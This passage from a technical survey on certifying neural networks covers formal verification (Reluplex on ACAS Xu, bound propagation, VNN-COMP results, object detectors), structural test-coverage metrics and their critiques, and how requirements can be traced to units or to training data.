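3. The incoming value of that ReLU is still 0, which does not fit. The program raises it to 0.5, and *x* with it.
4. The incoming value of ReLU(−*x*) becomes −0.5, so its outgoing value of 0 is correct. Everything now fits, and *x* = 0.5 answers the question.

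The program never had to consider whether either ReLU was on or off. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, only after it has corrected the same ReLU five times. After a split it recalculates the ranges of the other variables, which often determines whether other ReLUs are on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs fixed all the others. When the ranges contradict each other, the program abandons the case and undoes any later splits that played no part in the contradiction.

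### What it found in ACAS Xu

Developers first built ACAS Xu around a table that lists the right advisory for each situation. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and about 13,000 parameters. Earlier certification work included tests of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these didn't cover the situations between the tested points.

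Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, apparently those that did not require it to split cases, and the solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none. Katz and colleagues then tested Reluplex on ten properties relevant to flight safety. The times for these properties are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

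| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
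| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone follows: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
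| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

Reluplex found an input that violated property 8, where the network's output did not match the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 was also violated, but the engineers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. This proof attempt exposed a fault in the written property, which is useful because a safety case relies on the properties as much as on the network.

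Proofs can take much longer when they cover a larger input region. Katz and colleagues also tested whether the advisory stays the same when all five inputs change slightly. For one starting point, they proved this in 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, but needed about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

These results have two limits. Reluplex rounds numbers for speed, and its safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged. The properties also concern only the advisories. Showing that an aircraft following them avoids a collision requires a separate analysis of how both aircraft move.

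### One hidden layer is already hard

Reluplex failed to settle five of its 171 problems, and there is a theoretical reason to expect every verifier to have difficulty with some networks. Katz and colleagues argued that the verification problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in Katz and colleagues' argument. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input itself as the proposed solution, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead, because linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a violating input with that pattern exists. The same reasoning shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks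 whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs they have.

Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A construction with logic puzzles makes this plausible. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the player sets variables to true or false and has to satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". No known method solves all such puzzles quickly. One hidden layer is enough to express any of them, with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

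- Each condition gets one unit. For "A or not B or C" it is ReLU(B − A − C). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit gives 1 for the single combination that breaks the condition (A and C false, B true) and 0 for every other.
- Each variable *x* gets the two units ReLU(*x* − ½) and ReLU(½ − *x*). Their sum is ½ if *x* is 0 or 1, and smaller if *x* lies between them.
- The output adds up the units for the variables and subtracts the units for the conditions.

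With *v* variables, the output reaches *v*/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and no condition is broken. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach *v*/2 would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The network for a puzzle with 100 variables and 500 conditions has 700 hidden units, all in one layer.

Depth therefore does not create the worst-case difficulty. Depth does matter when the number of inputs is small and fixed, because one hidden layer can cut such an input space into only a modest number of pieces. With 4 inputs, the 10 units of the 61-parameter network can produce at most 386 of the 1,024 conceivable activation patterns, and a verifier can check each one. Extra layers can remove this limit, as Telgarsky's stacked tents show.

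Engineers rarely need to verify networks constructed to encode logic puzzles. For ordinary trained networks, a verifier's speed depends mostly on how tightly it can bound the values inside the network.

### Bounds that widen with every layer

Fast verifiers rely on bound propagation. They start with a range for every input and calculate, layer by layer, ranges that are guaranteed to contain every unit's value. The simplest version uses intervals. If each value *z*ⱼ going into a unit lies within *r*ⱼ of its midpoint, the weighted sum lies within

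$$\sum_j |w_j|\, r_j$$

of its own midpoint. To pass an interval through a ReLU, the program applies the ReLU to both ends. All this costs little more than running the network twice.

The intervals are always valid but can become far too wide. Take a network with two inputs and two units in each layer, in which every layer has the weights

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

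and biases large enough to keep every ReLU on. Multiplying *W* by itself gives the identity matrix, so two layers in sequence return the original inputs plus a constant. Ten layers do the same. If each input can vary by 0.1 in either direction, so can each value after the tenth layer.

Interval propagation overestimates how much the outputs can vary. In the first layer, the two units compute (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2 plus their biases, and each can vary by 0.1 × √2, or 0.141. They cannot both reach their highest values together, because the first is highest when *x*₂ is high and the second when *x*₂ is low. Interval propagation ignores this connection. In the second layer, it allows both units to be at their extremes at once and gives a variation of 0.2, when the true one is 0.1. Each layer widens the intervals by a factor of √2, so the calculated variation after ten layers is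 3.2, which is 32 times too wide, and after 20 layers it is 1,024 times too wide.

Suppose the output must stay within 1 of its midpoint. Interval propagation calculates a variation of 0.8 for a network with six such layers and 1.6 for one with eight, so it can prove the property only for the first, even though both networks respond identically to their inputs. The product bound on sensitivity loses precision in a similar way.

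How much the intervals widen at each layer also depends on the number of units. A layer of 64 units can have the same property with weights of ±1/8, and the intervals then widen eightfold per layer. After ten such layers, they are about a billion times too wide.

If a wide interval includes values both above and below zero, the program also cannot determine whether the ReLU is on or off, even if the real unit is always on. This uncertainty makes the next layer's intervals even wider.

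The matrix *W* is a chosen example, and trained networks need not behave this badly. Engineers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow, but this tends to lower its accuracy.

### Recovering the lost precision

Linear relaxation keeps track of dependencies between units that intervals lose. For each unit, the program stores two linear expressions in the network's inputs, one never above the unit's value and one never below it, instead of two numbers. In the ten-layer example, all ReLUs are on, so the expressions are exact. When the program traces the output back to the inputs, the terms in *x*₂ cancel, and the program finds the correct variation of 0.1.

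ReLUs that may be on or off still cause some loss. If the value *z* going into a ReLU can lie anywhere from *l* to *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, the program uses straight lines as limits:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Any α in this range gives a valid lower limit, and some choices lead to tighter results than others.

Splitting on a ReLU can remove error that linear relaxation leaves. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(*x*) for an *x* between −1 and 1, and the output subtracts one from the other, so it is always 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit between 0 and 1 and the output between −1 and 1. Linear relaxation with a lower-bound slope of α = ½ narrows the output bounds to −½ and ½, and no other α does better. If the program then splits on one of the ReLUs, it gets the exact output in both cases. If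 that ReLU is on, *x* is at least 0, so the other one is on too and the output is *x* − *x* = 0. If it is off, both units are 0, and so is the output.

This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch-and-bound. The program calculates bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits on an uncertain ReLU, calculates new bounds for both cases, and continues with any that remain unproven. The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose main developers are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, uses this method. It improves the values of α step by step with the same kind of method that trains networks, and uses a further set of adjustable numbers, β, to account for the on-or-off decisions when it calculates bounds. It processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

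This precision takes more computing time, because to get tight ranges for every layer, the program has to trace each one back through all the layers before it. Ten layers need about 55 such steps, compared with 10 for intervals, and 100 layers need about 5,050. The number of steps grows with the square of the depth, which is manageable. Splitting can take much longer, because each uncertain ReLU may double the number of cases, and 50 splits can produce more than 10¹⁵. Added layers can increase this number indirectly, by loosening the bounds and so leaving more ReLUs uncertain.

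### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 main sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main sets with 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

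α,β-CROWN won. It settled 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182, and left 209 open. A deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which attacks the network and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting, found 1,007 violations but only 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, so the gap is not due to splitting alone, but it suggests that finding violations is much easier than proving that none exist.

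The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. Three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including property 7, which Reluplex had not solved. Results for other networks were more mixed.

| Problem set | Layers | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 6 hidden | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
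| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | Convolutional or transformer | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small images, fully connected networks | 7 hidden, 250 units each | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Small colour photographs, 100 classes | 17 or 19 convolutional, 2 ordinary | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Network size alone evidently does not decide whether a verifier succeeds. Verifiers had little trouble with networks of up to 68 million parameters when only five inputs could vary, but they left a fair share of problems unsolved on much smaller networks with thousands of varying inputs. The percentages do not fairly compare difficulty across sets, because the photograph set excludes images that a basic linear relaxation could already verify, and the set with seven hidden layers allows only 30 seconds per problem.

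For the same reason, the table cannot show the effect of depth alone, and none of the problem sets was designed to do so. MetaRoom, a set of indoor images, comes closest with networks of four and six layers, but their sizes range from 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters. In a set with vision transformers, the networks were made both shallower and narrower to keep them verifiable, so depth and width changed together.

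Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University isolated the effect of width by training pairs of convolutional networks of the same design, one wider than the other. Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For small colour photographs with changes of up to two brightness steps, the verifier ran out of time on 658 images for the normal network and 1,433 for the wide one. With changes of up to eight steps, the numbers were 134 and 132. Extra width can therefore make verification much harder without any extra layers, but it does not always do so.

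Kaulen had trained these networks to be easy to verify, which also made them less accurate. With changes of up to two steps, the normal network classified 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer stable for 66.0 per cent. With eight steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent, and that accuracy would be too low for detecting pedestrians.

Another set was made with ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose state a verifier cannot easily determine. This makes the property harder to prove, although the network's behaviour has not changed. A failed proof may therefore reflect how a network computes its answers rather than a fault in them.

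In a safety case, the verifier also needs checking. The organisers included networks with one hidden layer that encode logic puzzles with known solutions, to catch tools that give wrong answers. Across the main sets, they counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from another established tool and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, even though two researchers at Stony Brook University had produced it in two months, largely by having an AI model write the code. Rounding remains a problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the installed network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, that verifiers output proofs that a small, separate program could check.

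### Proofs about object detectors

A property of an object detector has to define which changes in its bounding boxes are acceptable. *VerifIoU* (2024) considers a network that draws a single box around a runway, and requires that box to overlap sufficiently with the correct one for every small change to the image within a given range. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

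Bound propagation yields a range for each edge of the predicted box, and the verifier then needs the lowest possible IoU. Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide, from 0 to 40, and the predicted box has the right height. Its left edge lies between 7 and 13 and its right edge between 47 and 53. The overlap is then between 27 and 33 pixels wide, and the predicted box between 34 and 46. A verifier that bounds each arithmetic step separately combines the smallest overlap with the largest possible union:

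$$\frac{27}{40 + 46 - 27} = \frac{27}{59} \approx 0.46$$

This combination cannot occur, because an overlap of 27 requires the left edge to be at 13, but a box 46 pixels wide requires it to be at 7. If the verifier treats IoU as one function of the edges, the worst case has edges at 13 and 53 and an IoU of 27/53, or about 0.51. If the required IoU is 0.5, only this second calculation proves the property. *VerifIoU* compared both approaches on an industrial runway detector and found an overall benefit from bounding the whole function. It left non-maximum suppression and detectors such as YOLO to future work. It also left open the distance from the runway at which detection should be stable and how much overlap to require.

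The competition includes a much reduced version of YOLO. It replaces most of YOLOv2 with a far smaller network and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, which have 8,112 colour values, about 150 times fewer than images of 640 by 640 pixels. The network outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, 845 in all. For each of the 72 problems, the verifier must show that under any change to the image within a given limit, the network still assigns the same object to at least one box with enough confidence.

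This property leaves out several things that matter on a road. It applies to the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression, which may delete the box the proof relies on. It also allows any number of false alarms, so a detector that reported a pedestrian with high confidence in every cell of every image would pass.

Full-sized object detectors are even harder to verify. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of object detection in sonar images, describes formally verifying networks the size of YOLOX as infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources. The study instead measured how often attacks succeeded, and it states that this gives no guarantee.

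To verify the Audi network that suggests where a car should drive next, Cheng and colleagues analysed only its last few layers. They ran the training images through the network, recorded the lowest and highest value of every unit in one of the last layers, and started the proof from those ranges. These ranges alone were sometimes too loose, so they also recorded the differences between neighbouring units. The bounds then pass through only a few layers, which limits how much they can widen. The proof holds only while the values stay inside the recorded ranges, so the car needs a monitor that raises a warning when they do not.

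The images came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and lanes. Under these conditions, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when their second network detects a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on there, and suspected that the network itself was the reason. When they allowed all possible pixel values instead of the recorded ranges, verification always produced counterexamples, but these were images without texture, which no camera would record and experts rejected.

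### How much of the road a proof covers

In the YOLO problems, a proof that allows each of the 8,112 colour values to rise or fall by one brightness step covers about 10^3,870 different images. That is far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the side, the values along the outline may change by dozens of steps, and the proof then does not cover the new image.

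MetaRoom uses a more realistic kind of change, small camera movements. Its problems cover rotations such as a quarter of a thousandth of a degree and displacements such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 30 kilometres per hour travels that distance in about a millionth of a second. Even if every proof succeeded, covering one metre of approach to a single stationary object would take 50,000 proofs, and a change in the light would require a new set.

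The proofs for ACAS Xu span hundreds of feet and wide ranges of speed at once, because its inputs are physical quantities and engineers can describe dangerous situations as inequalities on those quantities. Engineers have no such inequalities for "pedestrian", so a proof about a detector has to start from one labelled image and covers only images nearly identical to it.

Some of the competition's problems avoid this by placing a second network in front of the one under test. This generator turns a few numbers into an image, for example the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The problem then has only five varying inputs, and a verifier can cover a continuous range of distances and surroundings in one proof. The proof applies only to images that the generator produces, so engineers still have to show by testing that these resemble what a camera on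 the road would record.

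## Tracing requirements and measuring test coverage inside a network, 2017 to 2026

Proofs about object detectors cover only images nearly identical to a labelled one, so most evidence about these networks has to come from tests. In conventional software, engineers measure structural coverage to find the parts of the program their tests missed, and use traceability to find the requirement each part implements. Since 2017, researchers have looked for equivalents of both in trained networks.

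### Why a few inputs run all the code

The program that evaluates a network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and applications of σ, and it executes the same lines for every input. The only decision is in ReLU, which checks whether the sum is positive. The code contains that decision once, however many units use it, so a single test covers both outcomes if one unit is on and another is off. Even MC/DC, which requires each condition to change the outcome of its decision on its own, adds no further requirement, because this decision has only one condition.

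*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified digits, photographs, PDF files and Android apps, or steered a car. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in all 15, and for most of the networks a single input was enough. Depth made no difference, as coverage reached 100 per cent both for a malware detector with two hidden layers and for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 94,059 units in dozens of layers. Code coverage is still useful for the software around the network, such as the code that removes duplicate bounding boxes, but it gives no information about the weights.

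### Counting the units that switch on

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. The tester chooses a threshold *t* and calculates

$$\frac{\text{number of units whose output exceeds } t \text{ in at least one test}}{\text{number of units}}$$

A ReLU unit that stays off in every test is a little like a line of code that never runs. Its output is always zero, so its outgoing weights never affect a result.

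Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a small example with two inputs, two hidden layers of three ReLUs each, and no biases:

$$\begin{aligned} a_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 + x_2) & \qquad b_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1 - 7a_2 + a_3)\\ a_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_2) & b_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(3a_1 + 6a_2 - 5a_3)\\ a_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) & b_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-a_1 + 4a_2 + 9a_3) \end{aligned}$$

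Three test inputs give these outputs, where 0 means that the unit is off:

| Test | *x*₁, *x*₂ | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0 | 6.7 |
| B | 0, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 1, −0.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 0 |

With a threshold of zero, test A covers four of the six units. Test B covers the other two, so the two tests together give complete neuron coverage. According to Sun and colleagues, a few inputs from the training data can be enough in larger networks too. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold, so a coverage figure means very little without it. When Pei and colleagues set the threshold at 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, ten random photographs covered at most 1.5 per cent of the units in their three photograph classifiers.

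The DeepXplore program searches for tests that raise coverage. It takes several networks trained for the same task and changes an input step by step to switch on an idle unit and make one network's output differ from the others'. It found thousands of these differences. For one road image, a steering network correctly turned left, but for a slightly darker version it turned right into the guardrail.

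Pei and colleagues illustrated the need for coverage with the example of a network that distinguishes faces from cars and has one unit that detects noses and another that detects red things. If the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car, random tests will rarely reveal the error. But neuron coverage would not require testing a clown either, because a pale face can activate the nose unit in one test and a red car can activate the red unit in another.

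### Finer measures on the same network

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single threshold with ranges. It records each unit's lowest and highest output over all the training data and divides the range between them into *k* equal sections. Multisection coverage is the share of these sections that the tests reach.

Suppose *k* is 4 and, during training, the outputs in the small network ranged from 0 to 5 in the first layer and from 0 to 10 in the second. Each section for *a*₁ is then 1.25 wide, and the unit's outputs of 1.4, 0 and 3.9 fall in three of its four sections. Across all six units, the three tests cover 13 of 24 sections.

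Ma and colleagues also counted outputs outside the training range. Strong activation coverage is the share of units that exceed their highest training value. Only *b*₂ does so, reaching 12 in test B, so coverage is one unit in six. Boundary coverage also counts outputs below the lowest training value. A ReLU whose lowest training value is zero can never go below it, so half of the boundary cases for such units are impossible. Two further measures are based on the most active units in each layer and on how these combine from one layer to the next.

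Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to pairs of units in adjacent layers. Two tests cover a pair if both of its units switch on or off between the tests and no other unit in the earlier layer does. Between tests A and B, all three *a* units switch, so the two tests cover no pair. Between B and C, *a*₁ is the only unit in the earlier layer that switches, and *b*₁ and *b*₃ switch with it, so these tests cover two of the nine pairs. In three other versions of the criterion, a large change in a unit's value can replace switching.

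| Measure | Tests A and B | Tests A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Multisection coverage, four sections per unit | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Units that were the most active in their layer at least once | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Different combinations of most active units | 2 | 3 |
| Pairs covered in the MC/DC style | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

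The paired measure is stricter than neuron coverage, but it loses the main point of MC/DC, which is to show that each condition independently affects the outcome. Between tests B and C, *a*₂ stays on while its output falls from 2 to 0.2. If only *a*₁ had changed, the sum inside *b*₁ would have been 2 × 3.9 − 7 × 2 = −6.2, and *b*₁ would have stayed off. The measure still counts the tests as showing that *a*₁ independently affects *b*₁, although the change in *a*₁ alone would not have switched *b*₁ on. In ordinary code, a condition is either true or false, so its value cannot change while it stays true.

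Sun and colleagues tried the measure on ten digit classifiers with three to five hidden layers, using a program that searched for pairs of tests. Coverage was at least 98.5 per cent in the six networks with three or four hidden layers. In the four with five layers, it was 98.4, 89.1, 86.9 and 86.7 per cent. Size does not fully explain the difference, since a network with 280 units in four layers reached 99.4 per cent and one with 269 units in five layers reached only 89.1. Pairs of units deeper in a network were generally harder to cover. Four networks with randomly chosen layer widths are a small sample, though, and the program may have left a pair uncovered either because its search failed or because no input can cover that pair.

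Deeper networks were not consistently harder to cover by the measures of Ma and colleagues. When they divided each unit's output range into 10,000 sections, 5,000 photographs covered 22.8 per cent of the sections in ResNet-50 and 13.5 per cent in VGG-19, which has far fewer layers and units.

### Too many patterns to cover

The strictest measure of this kind would require a test for every activation pattern. Ten ReLUs allow at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns, but 300 allow up to 2³⁰⁰, which is more than any test programme can cover. By comparison, 300 ReLUs arranged in six hidden layers of 50 form only 12,500 pairs of units in adjacent layers.

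Most of the conceivable patterns never occur. The small network has 64, but only 12 can occur, excluding the input (0, 0). For 300 ReLUs and five inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of *N*ⁿ/*n*! gives about 20 billion patterns, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ but still a very large number. Testers also have no list of the patterns that can occur, so they would not know when they had covered them all.

With images, the measure may stop distinguishing between tests. Ma and colleagues recorded only the most active unit in each layer. In their smallest network, which has 52 units, 10,000 images of digits produced 76 different combinations of these units. In both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 combinations, so counting combinations was nearly the same as counting images.

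### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Ma and colleagues were encouraged that adversarial examples raised coverage. In a digit classifier with 148 units, the original 10,000 test images pushed 13.5 per cent of the units above the highest value they had reached on the training data. Adding 10,000 adversarial images from one attack raised this to 27.7 per cent. But this also doubled the number of tests, and Ma and colleagues did not compare the result with adding 10,000 more ordinary digits. Adding thousands of adversarial images from another attack left the figure at 13.5 per cent.

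Zenan Li and colleagues gave a reason to distrust such results in the short paper *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, but natural images were very sparse there. A program that searches near natural images for wrong answers will therefore find them whether or not it tracks coverage. Li and colleagues concluded that the reported success in finding faults probably came from the search itself.

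The paired measure did no better in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). The study used 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each for a classifier of small colour photographs. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage. The study also found no moderate or strong positive correlation for five other structural measures.

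In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage by adding to existing attack programs a term that rewarded activating more units. Higher coverage led to tests that exposed fewer errors, images that looked less natural, and network answers that were spread less evenly over the classes.

DeepXplore's own results partly support this. In three runs on digits, adding coverage to the search reduced the disagreements found from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. Pei and colleagues still counted this as a success because the generated images differed more from their originals. They argued that variety matters more than the count, because a tester can easily produce hundreds of failures with a single cause.

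Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, defend coverage on different grounds, arguing that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are separate properties, even in conventional software. A test that exposes a bug may cover very little of a program, while a large set of ordinary tests may cover most of it and expose nothing. On this view, a weak correlation between coverage and adversarial examples does not show that coverage is useless.

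This reply is sound, but it doesn't explain what coverage inside a network is useful for. In conventional certification, engineers investigate why a line of code never ran, but they have nothing to look for when a unit never switched on, because nobody knows what the unit was for. *NPC* (2022) similarly objects that the earlier measures have no clear connection to the network's decision logic, and proposes following paths through the network instead.

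Newer coverage measures have their own problems. NLC, introduced in 2023, avoids thresholds by using the variance of each unit's output and how the units of a layer vary together. Kim and colleagues show that its value can fall when engineers add tests. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Its developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot tell how close they are to full coverage. And because it adds up all the layers, a single layer can dominate the total and hide what happens in the others.

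*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, studied coverage in language models. It compared inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain noise, a control the DeepGauge experiment lacked. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32 per cent more coverage, so most of the apparent sensitivity to faults was sensitivity to anything new. Coverage was a better measure of diversity, behaving as expected in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind and 30 of 33 for another. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs gave a gain of less than 5 per cent.

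Structural measures may enter certification anyway. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) considers them more likely to do so than other measures because they resemble those that assessors already know. On the evidence so far, a high coverage figure could support a claim that the tests are varied, but it should not lower anyone's estimate of how often the network fails.

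### What a unit stands for

If engineers knew what each unit does, they could interpret an uncovered unit and trace requirements to units. They can sometimes work this out in a small network, and researchers in the 1990s extracted rules from the units of such networks. For example, the unit *a*₁ is on whenever 4*x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive. If the inputs are a temperature and a pressure, an engineer can compare that condition with what they know about the machine.

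The unit *b*₁, in the next layer, takes more work to trace because it combines three others, each with its own condition. For positive *x*₁, it is on when *x*₂ is greater than −*x*₁/2, and for negative *x*₁, when *x*₂ is greater than *x*₁/15. The rule is still readable, but its boundary has a bend, and further layers can add many more, so depth makes this kind of tracing harder even with only two inputs.

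The inputs to a deep image network are pixels, which have no useful names to build a rule from, so researchers look at which images activate a unit instead. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues marked where each unit was most active and compared those places with areas that people had labelled as, for example, "lamp" or "grass". They accepted a match when the intersection over union exceeded 0.04, while a common threshold for an object detector's box is 0.5. This is a reasonable way to find out roughly what a unit responds to, but the match is too loose to support a safety case.

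Some units in image networks look like readable rules. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues traced a car unit in an image classifier to earlier units for windows, car bodies and wheels, with weights that favoured windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the same network, they found a unit that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and nobody can trace such a unit to one requirement. The network also spread its car feature over several units in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, so tracing a requirement about cars would lead to units that look irrelevant. Pei and colleagues likewise warned that engineers cannot always match a unit with a particular object or property.

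Later methods try to separate the mixed features. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's values as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. These features are often easier to name than the layer's units. But the sum only approximates the original values, so an assessor who approves the features has the same problem as one who approves rules extracted from a small network, because the vehicle still runs the original network.

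Another common method colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most for the answer. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the last layers. With some versions, the map barely changed, so it could not have been explaining what the network had learned in those layers. An assessor who receives such a map for a missed pedestrian should ask whether the method has passed such a test.

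For assurance, these methods are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Suppose engineers discover that a pedestrian detector depends heavily on units that respond to pavements. They can switch those units off, see whether detections disappear, and collect images of people on open roads. This gives them a specific hazard and a way to test for it. Finding no such dependence adds little to the safety case, because the engineers may have missed a unit or a feature spread over several units. Results can also be uneven, as Cheng and colleagues found when they tried to read road conditions from the later layers of Audi's network.

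### Tracing requirements to data

Engineers can instead trace requirements to the training data. They choose the training images but not the weights, so the images are the last place where they can record their intentions. Salay and colleagues had already pointed out that developers can specify what data to collect and check whether they have it.

Suppose a detector is required to find people in wheelchairs at dusk. The engineers turn this into a data requirement for a minimum number of images of such scenes, taken at stated distances and in stated lighting. They tag each image that meets the data requirement, set some aside for testing, and report the detector's results on those separately. An assessor can then trace the original requirement to the images and the test result, and trace any tagged image back to the requirement.

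Coverage can also be measured using the same tags. Sun and colleagues mention an approach that divides the possible inputs by scenario attributes that engineers define for the application. Ten attributes with three values each, such as weather, light and road type, give 59,049 combinations. If the engineers only require every pair of values to appear together in some image, there are 405 pairs to cover. Each image contains 45 pairs, so at least nine images are needed. The real minimum is somewhat higher because some pairs appear more than once, but a few hundred well-chosen images could cover each pair many times. These counts do not depend on the number of layers in the network. A missing combination is also easy to interpret, for example as "no images of snow at night".

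Tags can reveal omissions that neuron coverage would miss. If neither the training data nor the test data contain wheelchairs, the network may have no unit that responds to them, and the tests can still activate every unit. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the general objection that a test set with high neuron coverage might simply share many of the training set's biases.

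Tracing a requirement to training data does not show that the finished network meets it. A detector trained on 5,000 wheelchair images may still fail to find wheelchairs, so the engineers still depend on the test results. The trace also does not expose behaviour that nobody asked for. In conventional software, an assessor can find an unexplained function by reading the code. But if every wheelchair user in the training images has a companion, the detector may learn to rely on the companion, and an assessor who checks all the tags will find nothing wrong unless somebody tagged companions.

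## Evidence from test data and unfamiliar images, 2016 to 2026

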